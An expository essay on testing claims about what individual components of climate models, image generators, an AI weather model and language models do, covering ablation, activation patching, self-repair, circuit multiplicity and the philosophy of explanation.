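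An invented example shows how either replacement can work. Suppose the ocean is divided into three bands of equal area, and a model has two errors in the tropics, one from clouds and one from evaporation. Each error removes 18 units of heat.

| Source of the figures | Heat entering, south | Heat entering, tropics | Heat entering, north | Flow between south and tropics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | −10 | 30 | −20 | 10 southward |
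| Model | −10 | −6 | −20 | 2 northward |
| Model with observed sunlight | −10 | 12 | −20 | 4 southward |
| Model with observed evaporation | −10 | 12 | −20 | 4 southward |
| Model with both observed | −10 | 30 | −20 | 10 southward |

In the model's row the average is −12. The southern band loses only 10, which is 2 less than the average loss, so the calculation sends 2 units north. Correcting one error brings the average to −6 and reverses the flow. An investigator who corrected only the clouds would see the flow go in the right direction and might stop there, with half of the error remaining. But the flow would be 4 units instead of 10, which would suggest that something else was wrong.

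Given the later work, O'Loughlin and colleagues seem to put it too strongly when they write that the 1995 study isolated clouds as the cause. Correcting the clouds was enough to reverse the flow in most models, but in the later set, so was correcting the evaporation. The comparison also has weaknesses, since estimates of heat flux at the sea surface are less reliable than satellite measurements from above the atmosphere. Gleckler thought in 2004 that the two causes were closely intertwined and that modellers might have to separate them one model at a time.

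The problem has shrunk but remains. *Model Biases in the Atmosphere-Ocean Partitioning of Poleward Heat Transport*, by Donohoe, Fajber and colleagues, compared observations with three generations of climate models spanning more than 20 years of development. On average, the oceans in all three generations still carried too little heat towards the poles, with the largest shortfall near 40° south. The models also had too much evaporation in the tropics, which is consistent with Hack's suspicion. However, Donohoe and colleagues infer this from the pattern of the errors and did not replace any component.

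### Switching units off and on in an image generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) could intervene on a running model thousands of times. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The generators in the study produced scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. The researchers worked mainly on the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit produces a coarse map with one value for each region of the picture.

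The researchers first looked for units whose active areas matched objects in the generated pictures. A separate network labelled each pixel as tree, door, sofa and so on. They then scored each unit against each label by dividing the area that both covered by the area that either covered. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, across many colours, shapes and viewpoints.

This was only a correlation, so the researchers next forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. They defined a set's causal effect on an object as the average amount of that object in the pictures with the units on, minus the amount with the units off. Single units rarely controlled an object, and there were too many possible sets to test them all. The researchers therefore gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and used an optimisation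 procedure to find the weights that maximised the effect, with a penalty for using many units. They then ranked the units and switched off more and more of them. In pictures of churches, this gradually removed the trees but left the buildings.

Bau and colleagues switched off sets of 20 units in a generator of conference-room pictures, using a different set for each type of object. Across 1,000 pictures, this removed most of the pixels showing people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They suggest that a conference room is defined by its chairs, so the generator never learned to leave them out. They found something similar for windows in bedrooms. They did not rule out the alternative that more than 20 units draw the chairs; in a generator of living rooms, 65 units matched sofas.

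Switching units on gave less uniform results. The team forced the same 20 door units on at different places in pictures of churches. A door often appeared when the place was on a building, with a size, material and orientation that suited the wall, but none appeared in the sky or on a tree. The door units are therefore enough to produce a door only where the surroundings allow one, and later layers can suppress their effect elsewhere. The paper left open how they do so.

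The team used the same method to reduce ugly distortions in the generated pictures. In about ten minutes, a person picked out by eye 20 units that were active where the distortions appeared. The team then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and measured their distance from real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard statistic for which lower is better. Turning the 20 units off lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while turning off 20 random units instead gave 43.17. Human judges found the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were turned off.

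The random units are a useful control, but not a closely matched one. The researchers had chosen pictures in which the suspected units were unusually active, so switching those off changed more of the calculation than switching off 20 random units that might have been nearly idle. Twenty units as active as the suspected ones would have been a stricter control. Still, the difference in activity alone probably doesn't explain why the pictures improved, since most disturbances to a network make its output worse. Because of how the pictures were chosen, the drop from 43 to 27 applies to pictures prone to distortion, not to the generator's output in general.

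O'Loughlin and colleagues cite this study as an example of component-level understanding in machine learning. They say it would let someone claim that certain neurons produce the trees and that changing those neurons leaves the rest of the image the same. The claim about the trees is well supported, but the claim about the rest of the image is exaggerated. In some scenes, when the researchers removed a window, a picture appeared on the wall in its place. Researchers should therefore measure a component's side effects as well as its main effect.

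### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

Unlike a picture of a church, the output of a weather model has to satisfy certain equations to be realistic. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used this constraint in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* to study GraphCast, an AI weather model from DeepMind. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe and processes it in 16 steps, with 512 numbers at each point. Single numbers were hard to interpret, and even the best of them was almost useless for telling whether a tropical cyclone was present.

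The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the numbers after the eighth step. This second network learned 4,096 directions, called features, and had to rebuild the 512 numbers at each point from at most 32 of them. Feature 3243 was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins and followed individual storms as they moved. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the best single number among the 512 scored 0.01.

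Such a feature might be only a superficial detector, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out. It might respond to spinning air, for instance, without representing a hurricane as such. To find out what the feature did, they multiplied its activation by 1 + γ and let the forecast continue. The autoencoder rebuilds the 512 numbers imperfectly, so they added back whatever it had missed. The edit then simplifies to

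*v*′ = *v* + γ*αw*

where *v* stands for the 512 numbers at a point, *α* for the feature's activation there and *w* for its direction. With γ at zero, the model runs as usual. Where the feature is inactive, *α* is zero and the edit does nothing, so the change stays close to the storm at first.

They started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and ran it for ten days in 40 steps, making the same edit at each step. They used values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values produced stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre. The storm kept roughly to its path and faded over land, except at γ = 0.5, which produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

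Three checks tested whether the edited storms were physically possible. Air pressure has to match the weight of the air above, air flowing into a region has to go somewhere, and the wind circling a hurricane has to balance the pull of low pressure at its centre. For a storm with wind speed *v* at distance *r* from the centre, the last condition is approximately

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*

The left side is the inward pull, calculated from the slope of a surface of constant pressure, where *Z* is the surface's height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The right side contains the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength at that latitude is *f*. For moderate values of γ, the edit strengthened wind and pressure together, and the winds in the edited forecasts closely matched the winds implied by their own pressure fields.

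This is good evidence that the feature influences the storm's strength, but weaker evidence that it represents a hurricane with all its physics. The paper acknowledges that later steps may have brought wind and pressure back into balance after the edit. Editing a feature that represented only spinning air might therefore have had much the same result. The main text reports no comparable edit of another feature, such as one equally active near the storm but apparently about something else. Without that control, it is hard to judge how specific the effect is to feature 3243.

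The experiment also did not fully test whether the feature is necessary or sufficient for a hurricane. Switching the feature off would require γ = −1, but the lowest value tested was −0.5. Multiplying the feature's activation cannot create a storm in calm air, because the activation there is zero. Adding the feature to a quiet patch of tropical ocean would show whether it can start a hurricane as well as strengthen one. Other features in the study have had no causal test, including two that track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice even though GraphCast receives no ice data.

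### Tracing an addition

Researchers who trace a circuit try to follow a model's calculation from input to answer, with each feature as one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from features that are easier to interpret than the network's own units, and used it to map which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because each map was only a hypothesis about the original model, they tested such maps by suppressing or activating features in the original and checking whether later features and the answer changed as predicted.

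One of the prompts asked for 36 + 59. The map showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the sum must end in 5. A sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 can only be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

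The two accounts predict different results for the same intervention. Suppose an investigator replaced the last-digit calculation for 6 + 9 with the one for 1 + 1. If the model uses the school method, the carry would disappear too, leaving 3 + 5 = 8 in the tens column and an answer of 82. If it uses two separate paths, the rough size would stay the same and only the last digit would change, giving 92. Asking the model how it adds could not settle which account is right, because its explanation is just another output. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, separately from how it learned to add.

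Lindsey and colleagues report that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful map covers only one prompt and leaves out part of the calculation. The addition example was chosen from the successes, so it shows that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often.

By 2026, researchers had many methods for tracing but no agreed standard of proof. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and treat finding a circuit and verifying it causally as separate tasks. They propose a common framework for judging claims, and list incompleteness, scale and generalisation to new cases among the open problems. They also warn that larger models may develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace. Their survey leaves unclear whether current methods can catch the important failures that behavioural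 tests miss. Verification has advanced further for small, well-defined claims, such as those He and colleagues certified about sets of heads.

Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* that researchers have not yet applied these methods extensively to weather models. Their software displays GraphCast's internal values on a map. A user picks a region with a weather pattern of interest, and the software finds the combinations of values that vary most there. For a trough of low pressure over North America, the leading combination was negative to the west of the trough and positive to the east, and the same pairing appeared at other troughs around the hemisphere. Another combination closely followed humidity in the tropics. The team changed none of these values, so it describes its findings as possible connections, which the procedure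 at the start of this section could test.

### Is swapping a part just another input-output test?

A sceptic could say that none of these experiments goes beyond statistical understanding, because the investigator changes some numbers and watches others change, as in any perturbation test. O'Loughlin and colleagues call this objection to the cloud study misguided. They reply that the study isolated the clouds as the cause, and that the sunlight clouds reflect has an intelligible physical link to the heat that reaches the sea. This link helps make the diagnosis credible, but it cannot answer the objection alone, because evaporation has an equally intelligible link to the ocean's heat.

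The sceptic is right about the form of the experiment. The model can be written as *f*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* is the calculation up to the component and *f* is everything after it. Changing the component's value is then a perturbation test on *f*, with the component as its input. It has the usual difficulties of such tests, because the investigator has to choose a baseline and can push *f* into conditions that never occur, as happened when MacMillan and Ouellette turned their feature up by half.

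Because the test is on a part of the model, it can support a causal claim about that part. Someone who can vary only *x* learns about *f* and *h* combined, and so cannot distinguish the device that computes *a*(*b* + *c*) from the one that computes *ab* + *ac*. Setting the middle value by hand breaks the connection between *x* and the component, so any change in the output must have come through the component. The investigator can then say that this part, in this model, makes this difference to the output, which can be true of one device and false of the other.

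The boundary between a model and its input is partly a matter of choice. O'Loughlin and colleagues count switching off some of a network's input data as a source of statistical understanding. But if the network is a cloud scheme inside a climate model, its inputs are internal values of the climate model. Switching one off is then an input-output test of the network and also an intervention on a part of the climate model. The same experiment can therefore support a component-level claim about the climate model but only a statistical claim about the network.

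Such a test does not show how the part works internally. Replacing the simulated effect of clouds with satellite data does not reveal whether the cloud scheme makes too many clouds, makes them too thick or puts them in the wrong place. To find out, a modeller has to repeat the procedure on the scheme's own parts.

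## Checking a claim about what a component does

An experiment on a component can run as planned and still support a false claim, usually because the rest of the model responded in a way the investigator hadn't accounted for. This can happen even in a model with only two components.

### Shares that do not add up to 100%

Suppose a model's output depends on components A and B, which both have the value 1, and ablating a component sets it to 0. The effect of ablation on the output depends on how the model combines A and B.

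| Output | Both on | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is max(A, B), the larger of the two values, removing either component changes nothing when A and B are equal. The components' separate shares then sum to 0%, even though removing both reduces the output to zero. If the output is A × B, removing either component reduces it to zero, so each seems responsible for 100% of the output and the shares sum to 200%.

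The last column measures how far the effects are from adding up:

interaction = *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) − *f*(1, 0) + *f*(0, 0)

Here *f*(1, 0) is the output with A on and B off. A negative value means the components can substitute for each other, and a positive value means each depends on the other. Shapley values would give each component half the credit in both cases. The shares then add up, but they don't distinguish a model with a spare component from one that fails if either component breaks.

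To check a claim about what a component does, investigators need to remove components together as well as separately, but the number of ablations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which means 144 single ablations, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Investigators therefore have to choose the combinations they have some reason to suspect, such as heads that pass on the same information.

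### Tracing errors in climate models

Climate scientists and philosophers have argued over whether interactions like these make it impossible to trace a model's errors to its parts. Lenhard and Winsberg, who coined the term fuzzy modularity, claimed in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010) that analytic understanding of complex climate models is "either extremely difficult or even impossible". By analytic understanding, they mean the ability to identify how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures.

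O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, gives their reasons. One is fuzzy modularity. Another is that programmers add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the current version of the whole model but may not work in any other version. Later code then comes to depend on the earlier code, including the kludges.

Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, counts tuning, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its results fit observations, among the practices that erode the separation between parts. Suppose a cloud scheme reflects 3 units too much sunlight, and modellers have adjusted another part to let in 3 units too many, so the total is right. If someone then installs a perfect cloud scheme, the total will be wrong by 3 units and the new scheme will appear to be at fault. To avoid this mistake, a modeller can compare the cloud scheme's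 own output with observations of clouds, as well as the whole model's output with observations of the climate.

Lenhard and Winsberg also cited the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1989 and ran many models under the same conditions, partly in the hope of attributing their strengths and weaknesses to sub-models. Its organisers had only limited success at this, and later projects scaled back or postponed the goal. O'Loughlin replies that this evidence doesn't support their conclusion. AMIP compared 31 groups' models, which differed in many ways at once, and the knowledge of how each one worked stayed largely with the team that built it. Tracing errors would have been hard under those conditions even if each model had been easy to understand.

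Lenhard and Winsberg also acknowledged successes. Several of AMIP's 26 diagnostic subprojects, including the study that replaced simulated clouds with observed ones, identified sources of error. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States studied their own model alone, running it nearly 300 times, and traced excess warmth mainly to its cloud components.

O'Loughlin complains that "how much each sub-model contributes" is obscure, since a critic could always ask whether the clouds caused 100% or 50% of the error. The table above suggests why this question has no good answer. When the output is A × B, no particular percentage of it is due to A. But setting A to 0 while B stays at 1 definitely lowers the output from 1 to 0. Lenhard and Winsberg therefore seem right that strong interactions make it impossible to divide an error among the parts, but wrong if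 they mean that nobody can trace an error to a part.

O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that climate models have fuzzy modularity and say that the documented successes don't amount to a full understanding of any model. They give the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pattern of tropical rain that travels eastward, as an example of behaviour that modellers struggle to explain from a model's parts.

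In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling": to understand cause and effect, make no more than one change to a model at a time. This keeps an investigator from confusing the effects of two changes. But someone who followed the rule strictly, always restoring one part before changing the next, would never discover that two parts can stand in for each other. An investigator who knows what each change does alone can safely make both together.

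### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of how a climate model or a brain works, so it is hard to tell when a method for studying one has given a wrong answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early game consoles, because engineers know what every part of it does. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run video games, and treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the processor's behaviours.

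Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and removing one can stop a single game because that game happens to use the operation differently from the others. Results from these three games are unlikely to apply to a fourth.

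The other methods gave similarly mixed results. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples shown in the paper was directly involved in setting it. Granger causality, a statistical method for finding which regions influence which others, detected the influence of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator, where results collect, but not the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that condenses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns recovered the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the processor computes.

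None of this led to the account an engineering student learns, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording attribute this as much to the behaviours they tested as to their methods. Starting a game involves many operations at once. If the processor had repeated a single addition, removing transistors might have revealed the adder.

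Processors differ from brains and trained networks, and the researchers warn against generalising too freely. A processor has far less redundancy than a brain, so ablation should if anything be easier to interpret. The study also applied the methods in a deliberately naive way, without the follow-up experiments that a good laboratory would run. It still gives a strong reason to doubt that a component is specific to one task just because removing it disrupts that task and spares two others. The component may do something general that the other two didn't require. An investigator can check by designing tasks that share a single operation. If the component is part of an adder, removing it should disrupt every task that uses that adder.

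### When later layers compensate

Language models complicate ablation further because later layers can respond to the loss of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next word. The researchers could therefore measure a layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect is how much its own addition raises the score of the model's preferred word. Its total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although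 one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output should also harm the later layers that depend on it.

The later layers had made up for part of the loss. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the preferred word's score. Some late layers of another type normally lower that score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer there directly added 10 points to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

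McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. They add that important components may be the ones whose loss a network compensates for best. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this self-repair, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it, and the cause remains unknown.

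The investigator can check for self-repair by recording the later components' values during the ablation. In self-repair, a later component's value changes, whereas in the max(A, B) example B keeps the same value when A is removed. The investigator can also hold the later components at their original values. If the output drops when they are held fixed but barely changes when they are allowed to vary, the later components are compensating for the ablation.

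Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also looked for self-repair, but they removed single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

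Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. A figure such as 70% is therefore an average over many prompts and may be far off for a particular prompt.

Rushing and Nanda also found that perhaps 30% of the repair involved no other component taking over. Before the model scores the next word, it divides the running total by a number *S* that reflects the total's size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more. When nothing else responds, the change in the correct word's score is

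Δscore = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × score + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect

Suppose the word's score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the score falls by 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

How often rescaling boosts the remaining contributions depends on the replacement value. For one head in a small model, on the words where it mattered most, this happened 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its value from an unrelated text, and every time when it was replaced with zero. Setting the output of another head in the same model to zero could raise the correct word's score even when that head had been helping. Trying two or three replacement values can show whether a result depends on the choice.

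Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that something closely related to this compensation happens all the time, not only in response to damage. They measured what each layer adds to the running total and compared the directions of these additions over about 100,000 words and word fragments. In five of seven families of language models, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to partly undo what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the two additions, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was about −0.2. If both additions are equally large, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

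The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the networks learned it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Removing a layer should therefore also remove the correction that follows it, and the measured effect will be smaller than the layer's own contribution even though no other component has replaced it. Patrawala and colleagues propose that layers add candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, a feature found in one layer's output may be gone one layer later. Phi and GPT-2 were the two families without the pattern, so results on self-correction may not carry over between GPT-2 and newer models.

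### Patches that create the effect they measure

Activation patching can also produce a large effect through a component that does not contribute to the model's normal behaviour. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 for patches that change only one direction in a component's values. Researchers also edit learned features this way.

Suppose a component holds two numbers, *p* and *q*. The first is 1 when the answer should be "Mary" and −1 when it should be "John", but no later part of the model reads it. Later parts do read *q*, but *q* is 0 on every ordinary input. The information about the name actually travels through another component, *r*, and the model's preference for "Mary" is

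score = *r* + 2*q*

On the original prompt *r* is 1 and the score is 1. On the altered prompt *r* is −1 and the score is −1.

An investigator now patches the direction in which *p* and *q* increase together. Along this direction, the original values (1, 0) and the altered values (−1, 0) differ by one unit of *p* and one of *q*. The patch adds that difference to the altered run, which changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises the score from −1 to 1. This restores 100% of the difference between the prompts, but only by giving *q* a value it never has in normal use.

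Replacing the whole component reveals the mistake, because the values become (1, 0), *q* is still 0, and the score stays at −1. It is a warning sign when patching part of a component has a much larger effect than patching all of it. The investigator can also check whether the patched values fall within the range that the component produces on ordinary inputs.

A patch along a mixed direction isn't always misleading. If *q* also changed with the name on ordinary inputs, the patch would act through a route the model really uses, and replacing the whole component would also move the score. Comparing the patch with the full replacement can therefore support the claim as well as undermine it.

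### More than one circuit for the same task

Researchers often look for a circuit by removing components one at a time and leaving out those whose removal makes no difference. If the output is max(A, B), the circuit they find depends on which component they remove first. If they start with A, removing it changes nothing, so they leave it out. Removing B then destroys the output, so they keep B and report it as the circuit. If they start with B, they report A. Either component is sufficient on its own, so it is wrong to call one of them the only circuit.

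Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that small trained networks can have several circuits for one behaviour, each of which passes the usual tests. This is consistent with the certificates that He and colleagues produced for sets of attention heads, because a certificate that three heads suffice does not rule out that three others would too.

Finding one circuit is enough to show that a few components can carry out the task, but not to prevent the behaviour, because another circuit may still work when the first is switched off. Anyone trying to prevent the behaviour should search again with the first circuit disabled, and also try searching in a different order, until further searches find nothing. Even then, they should report how hard they looked.

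### Whether a cyclone feature represents cyclones

Researchers can also give a component the wrong label. For the transistors whose activity followed pixel brightness, a label based on that match would have been convincing but wrong. Researchers usually label the features that sparse autoencoders find in weather models the same way, by matching them to something in the data.

The most detailed study of such a match is Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They used GraphCast, the model in which MacMillan and Ouellette had strengthened and weakened a hurricane, and compared its features with 205 real cyclones at 2,115 points in time in 2018 and 2019. For position, they measured the overlap between the places where a feature was active and the places that the cyclones covered:

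F1 = 2 × (places in both) / (places where the feature is active + places under a cyclone)

The best feature in the main autoencoder had a median score of 0.512. If a feature were active at 100 places and cyclones covered 100, that score would mean they shared about 51 places. The next best feature scored 0.203. The best feature also followed the shape of the low pressure around a storm, with a median rank correlation of 0.644.

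These figures make "cyclone feature" a reasonable first label, but the match varied over the life of a storm. During Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the overlap reached 0.846 when the storm was strongest, but the feature was weak and patchy early on, when the cyclone was already present. A label such as "well-developed cyclone" or "deep tropical low" might fit better. From the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers onwards, the best features matched the cyclones' positions six hours later better than their present positions. This is consistent with GraphCast forecasting six hours ahead, but it makes "there is a cyclone here" a slightly wrong label for those features.

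No single feature accounted for the whole match, either. Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of features for each attribute, which would be 1 if one feature accounted for the whole match and 10 if ten features contributed equally. This number was about 18 for position and 60 for the pressure pattern.

Cyclones combine low pressure, strong winds and heavy rain, so a feature that responded only to low pressure over warm seas would also overlap with cyclones. Liu and colleagues list this co-occurrence as one possible source of the pattern they found. The other two are how GraphCast stores information and how the autoencoder divides it up, and their data cannot separate the three. To choose between two labels for a feature, an investigator needs cases that fit one but not the other, such as a deep low outside the tropics or a young cyclone with little fall in pressure.

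Liu and colleagues say that their results establish correspondence but not use, which would take interventions to test. MacMillan and Ouellette intervened on a similar feature and found evidence of use, but they did not determine what the feature represents.

### Why a failed search does not show absence

Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random starting point. The best score for matching a feature to the cyclones' position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five. A researcher who required a score of 0.4 would have reported a cyclone feature from some of these autoencoders but not others. In one autoencoder, different features best matched the cyclones' position and their pressure pattern.

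A looser arrangement did recur, in which several features shared each attribute and a smaller group matched both position and pressure. This arrangement may be more reliable to report than any single feature. However, the team did not vary the number of features in the autoencoder or how many could be active at once, and changing either might alter the arrangement.

A search can also fail because its method cannot detect how the information is encoded. Suppose a network marks a cyclone by having exactly one of two units on, and marks its absence by having both on or both off, with all four combinations equally common. Each unit is then on half the time whether or not there is a cyclone, so neither unit, nor any weighted sum of the two, is correlated with cyclones. Checking whether exactly one unit is on would still identify every cyclone. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states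 the general point as a theorem: a probe cannot prove that a distinction is absent from a model if it merges the states that differ.

Ablation gives no better evidence of absence, because another component may do the same job once the first is removed. The model's behaviour is sometimes more informative. If GraphCast moves a storm to the right place, its calculation must depend on where the storm is, whatever the autoencoder finds.

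A failed search is some evidence that a signal is absent if the same method can find signals known to be present. To test this, the investigator can train a copy of the network to store a known signal, or add one artificially at a realistic strength, and run the same search. If the search finds the planted signal in 19 of 20 attempts, a failure to find the real one is fair evidence that nothing of that kind and strength is there, but it doesn't rule out signals stored in other ways.

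### What to report

A credible claim about a component should come with the following:

- The exact component and model version, and, for a learned feature, how well the best match does when someone trains the autoencoder again.
- The replacement value, and whether another value gives the same result.
- The effects of removing the component, of supplying it, and of removing it together with likely substitutes, including any changes in later components.
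- The inputs and tasks, with the spread of the results as well as their average.
- The effect of changing matched control components, and a check that the changed values occur in ordinary runs.
- Any rival labels or other circuits that fit as well, and how thoroughly the investigator searched for them.
- For a claim that something is absent, how often the same search finds a planted example.

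## Answering what-if questions about a model

A well-tested claim about a component is useful for making predictions, such as that a less reflective cloud scheme would let more heat into the tropical ocean. People who know only how a model's outputs respond to its inputs can also make predictions, but about different changes.

### Explanation as answering what-if questions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward tied explanation to predictions of this kind. He argued that an explanation shows how an outcome would have been different if the factors it cites had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand would not change the weather. Low air pressure does help explain the storm, because higher pressure would have changed the weather.

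Pushing the needle is what Woodward calls an intervention, a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Anyone with the right access can intervene on a model by setting one value and leaving the rest alone, which nobody can do with the air pressure over an ocean.

A relation explains something only if it holds under at least some interventions. The wider the range of interventions, the more what-if questions we can use it to answer. For example, if a spring stretches by 1 cm for every 100 g hung from it, we can use that rule to predict the stretch for many light weights, but not for a weight heavy enough to bend the spring out of shape.

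Jebeile and colleagues measure intelligibility by the number of what-if questions someone can answer correctly, a measure they take from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. A literal count would mean little, because someone can ask endlessly many questions just by varying one temperature. It is more informative to sort the questions by what is changed in each: an input within the familiar range, an input outside it, a part of the model, or the model's training.

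### Four kinds of change

Suppose a neural network has replaced the cloud scheme in a climate model, and someone asks how the network would respond if the air over a patch of ocean were slightly more humid. Statistical understanding is enough if the training data contain plenty of similar air. They can predict the answer from the network's past responses, check it with a single run, and use the network's test errors to judge how far to trust it. Component-level understanding might explain the answer but would seldom change it.

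The investigator has to judge what is familiar by the training data, not by eye. Jebeile and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify them.

Anyone can run a network on an input outside its training range, but past accuracy is little evidence that the output will be right. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) explain that different types of model behave differently there. A linear regression continues its straight line, while a random forest never predicts more rain than its training data contained. A neural network's answer depends on its fitted weights, and training gives no reason to expect those weights to work far from the data. When the team trained networks in different ways on the same data, the networks' predictions outside the training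 range differed drastically.

Statistical understanding can still help with unfamiliar inputs. Beucler and colleagues mention two networks from other studies, one for ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms, that stayed accurate in a warmer climate. Both relied heavily on velocities, which warming changes only slightly. Someone who knows which inputs a network depends on, and which of those will move outside the range of its training data, can make a reasonable guess about where it will fail.

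Statistical understanding cannot answer questions about what would happen if a part changed, because two models with the same outputs can respond differently to the same fault, as the devices that compute *a*(*b* + *c*) and *ab* + *ac* can. The answer depends on what the part does and how the rest of the model uses its output.

Some what-if questions are about how the model would have turned out with other data, another loss function or another random starting point. Even a complete account of the finished network isn't enough to answer these directly, because different training might have produced different components. For example, He and colleagues studied recurrent networks that were equally accurate but had circuits of different sizes. The usual way to answer such questions is to retrain the model.

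An experiment can mix these last two kinds of question. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) compares AI climate models trained with and without a constraint that makes them conserve energy. After each time step, the constraint shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount to balance the energy budget. The researchers introduce it during the last phase of training, so the models can differ in their weights as well as in the constraint. Switching the constraint off in a finished model would separate its direct effect from the effect of the different weights.

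### Three ways to make a network obey conservation laws

O'Loughlin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that component-level understanding may help scientists answer a wider range of what-if questions. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin makes this claim without the "may" and gives it as the main reason why such understanding makes a model credible. When a model behaves unexpectedly, scientists who know its components can ask whether the behaviour would persist if they altered a particular parameterization, module or physical constraint, and design a test to find out. They can then tell decision-makers when and why to trust the model. O'Loughlin accepts that such explanations will always be incomplete, especially when components interact in nonlinear ways.

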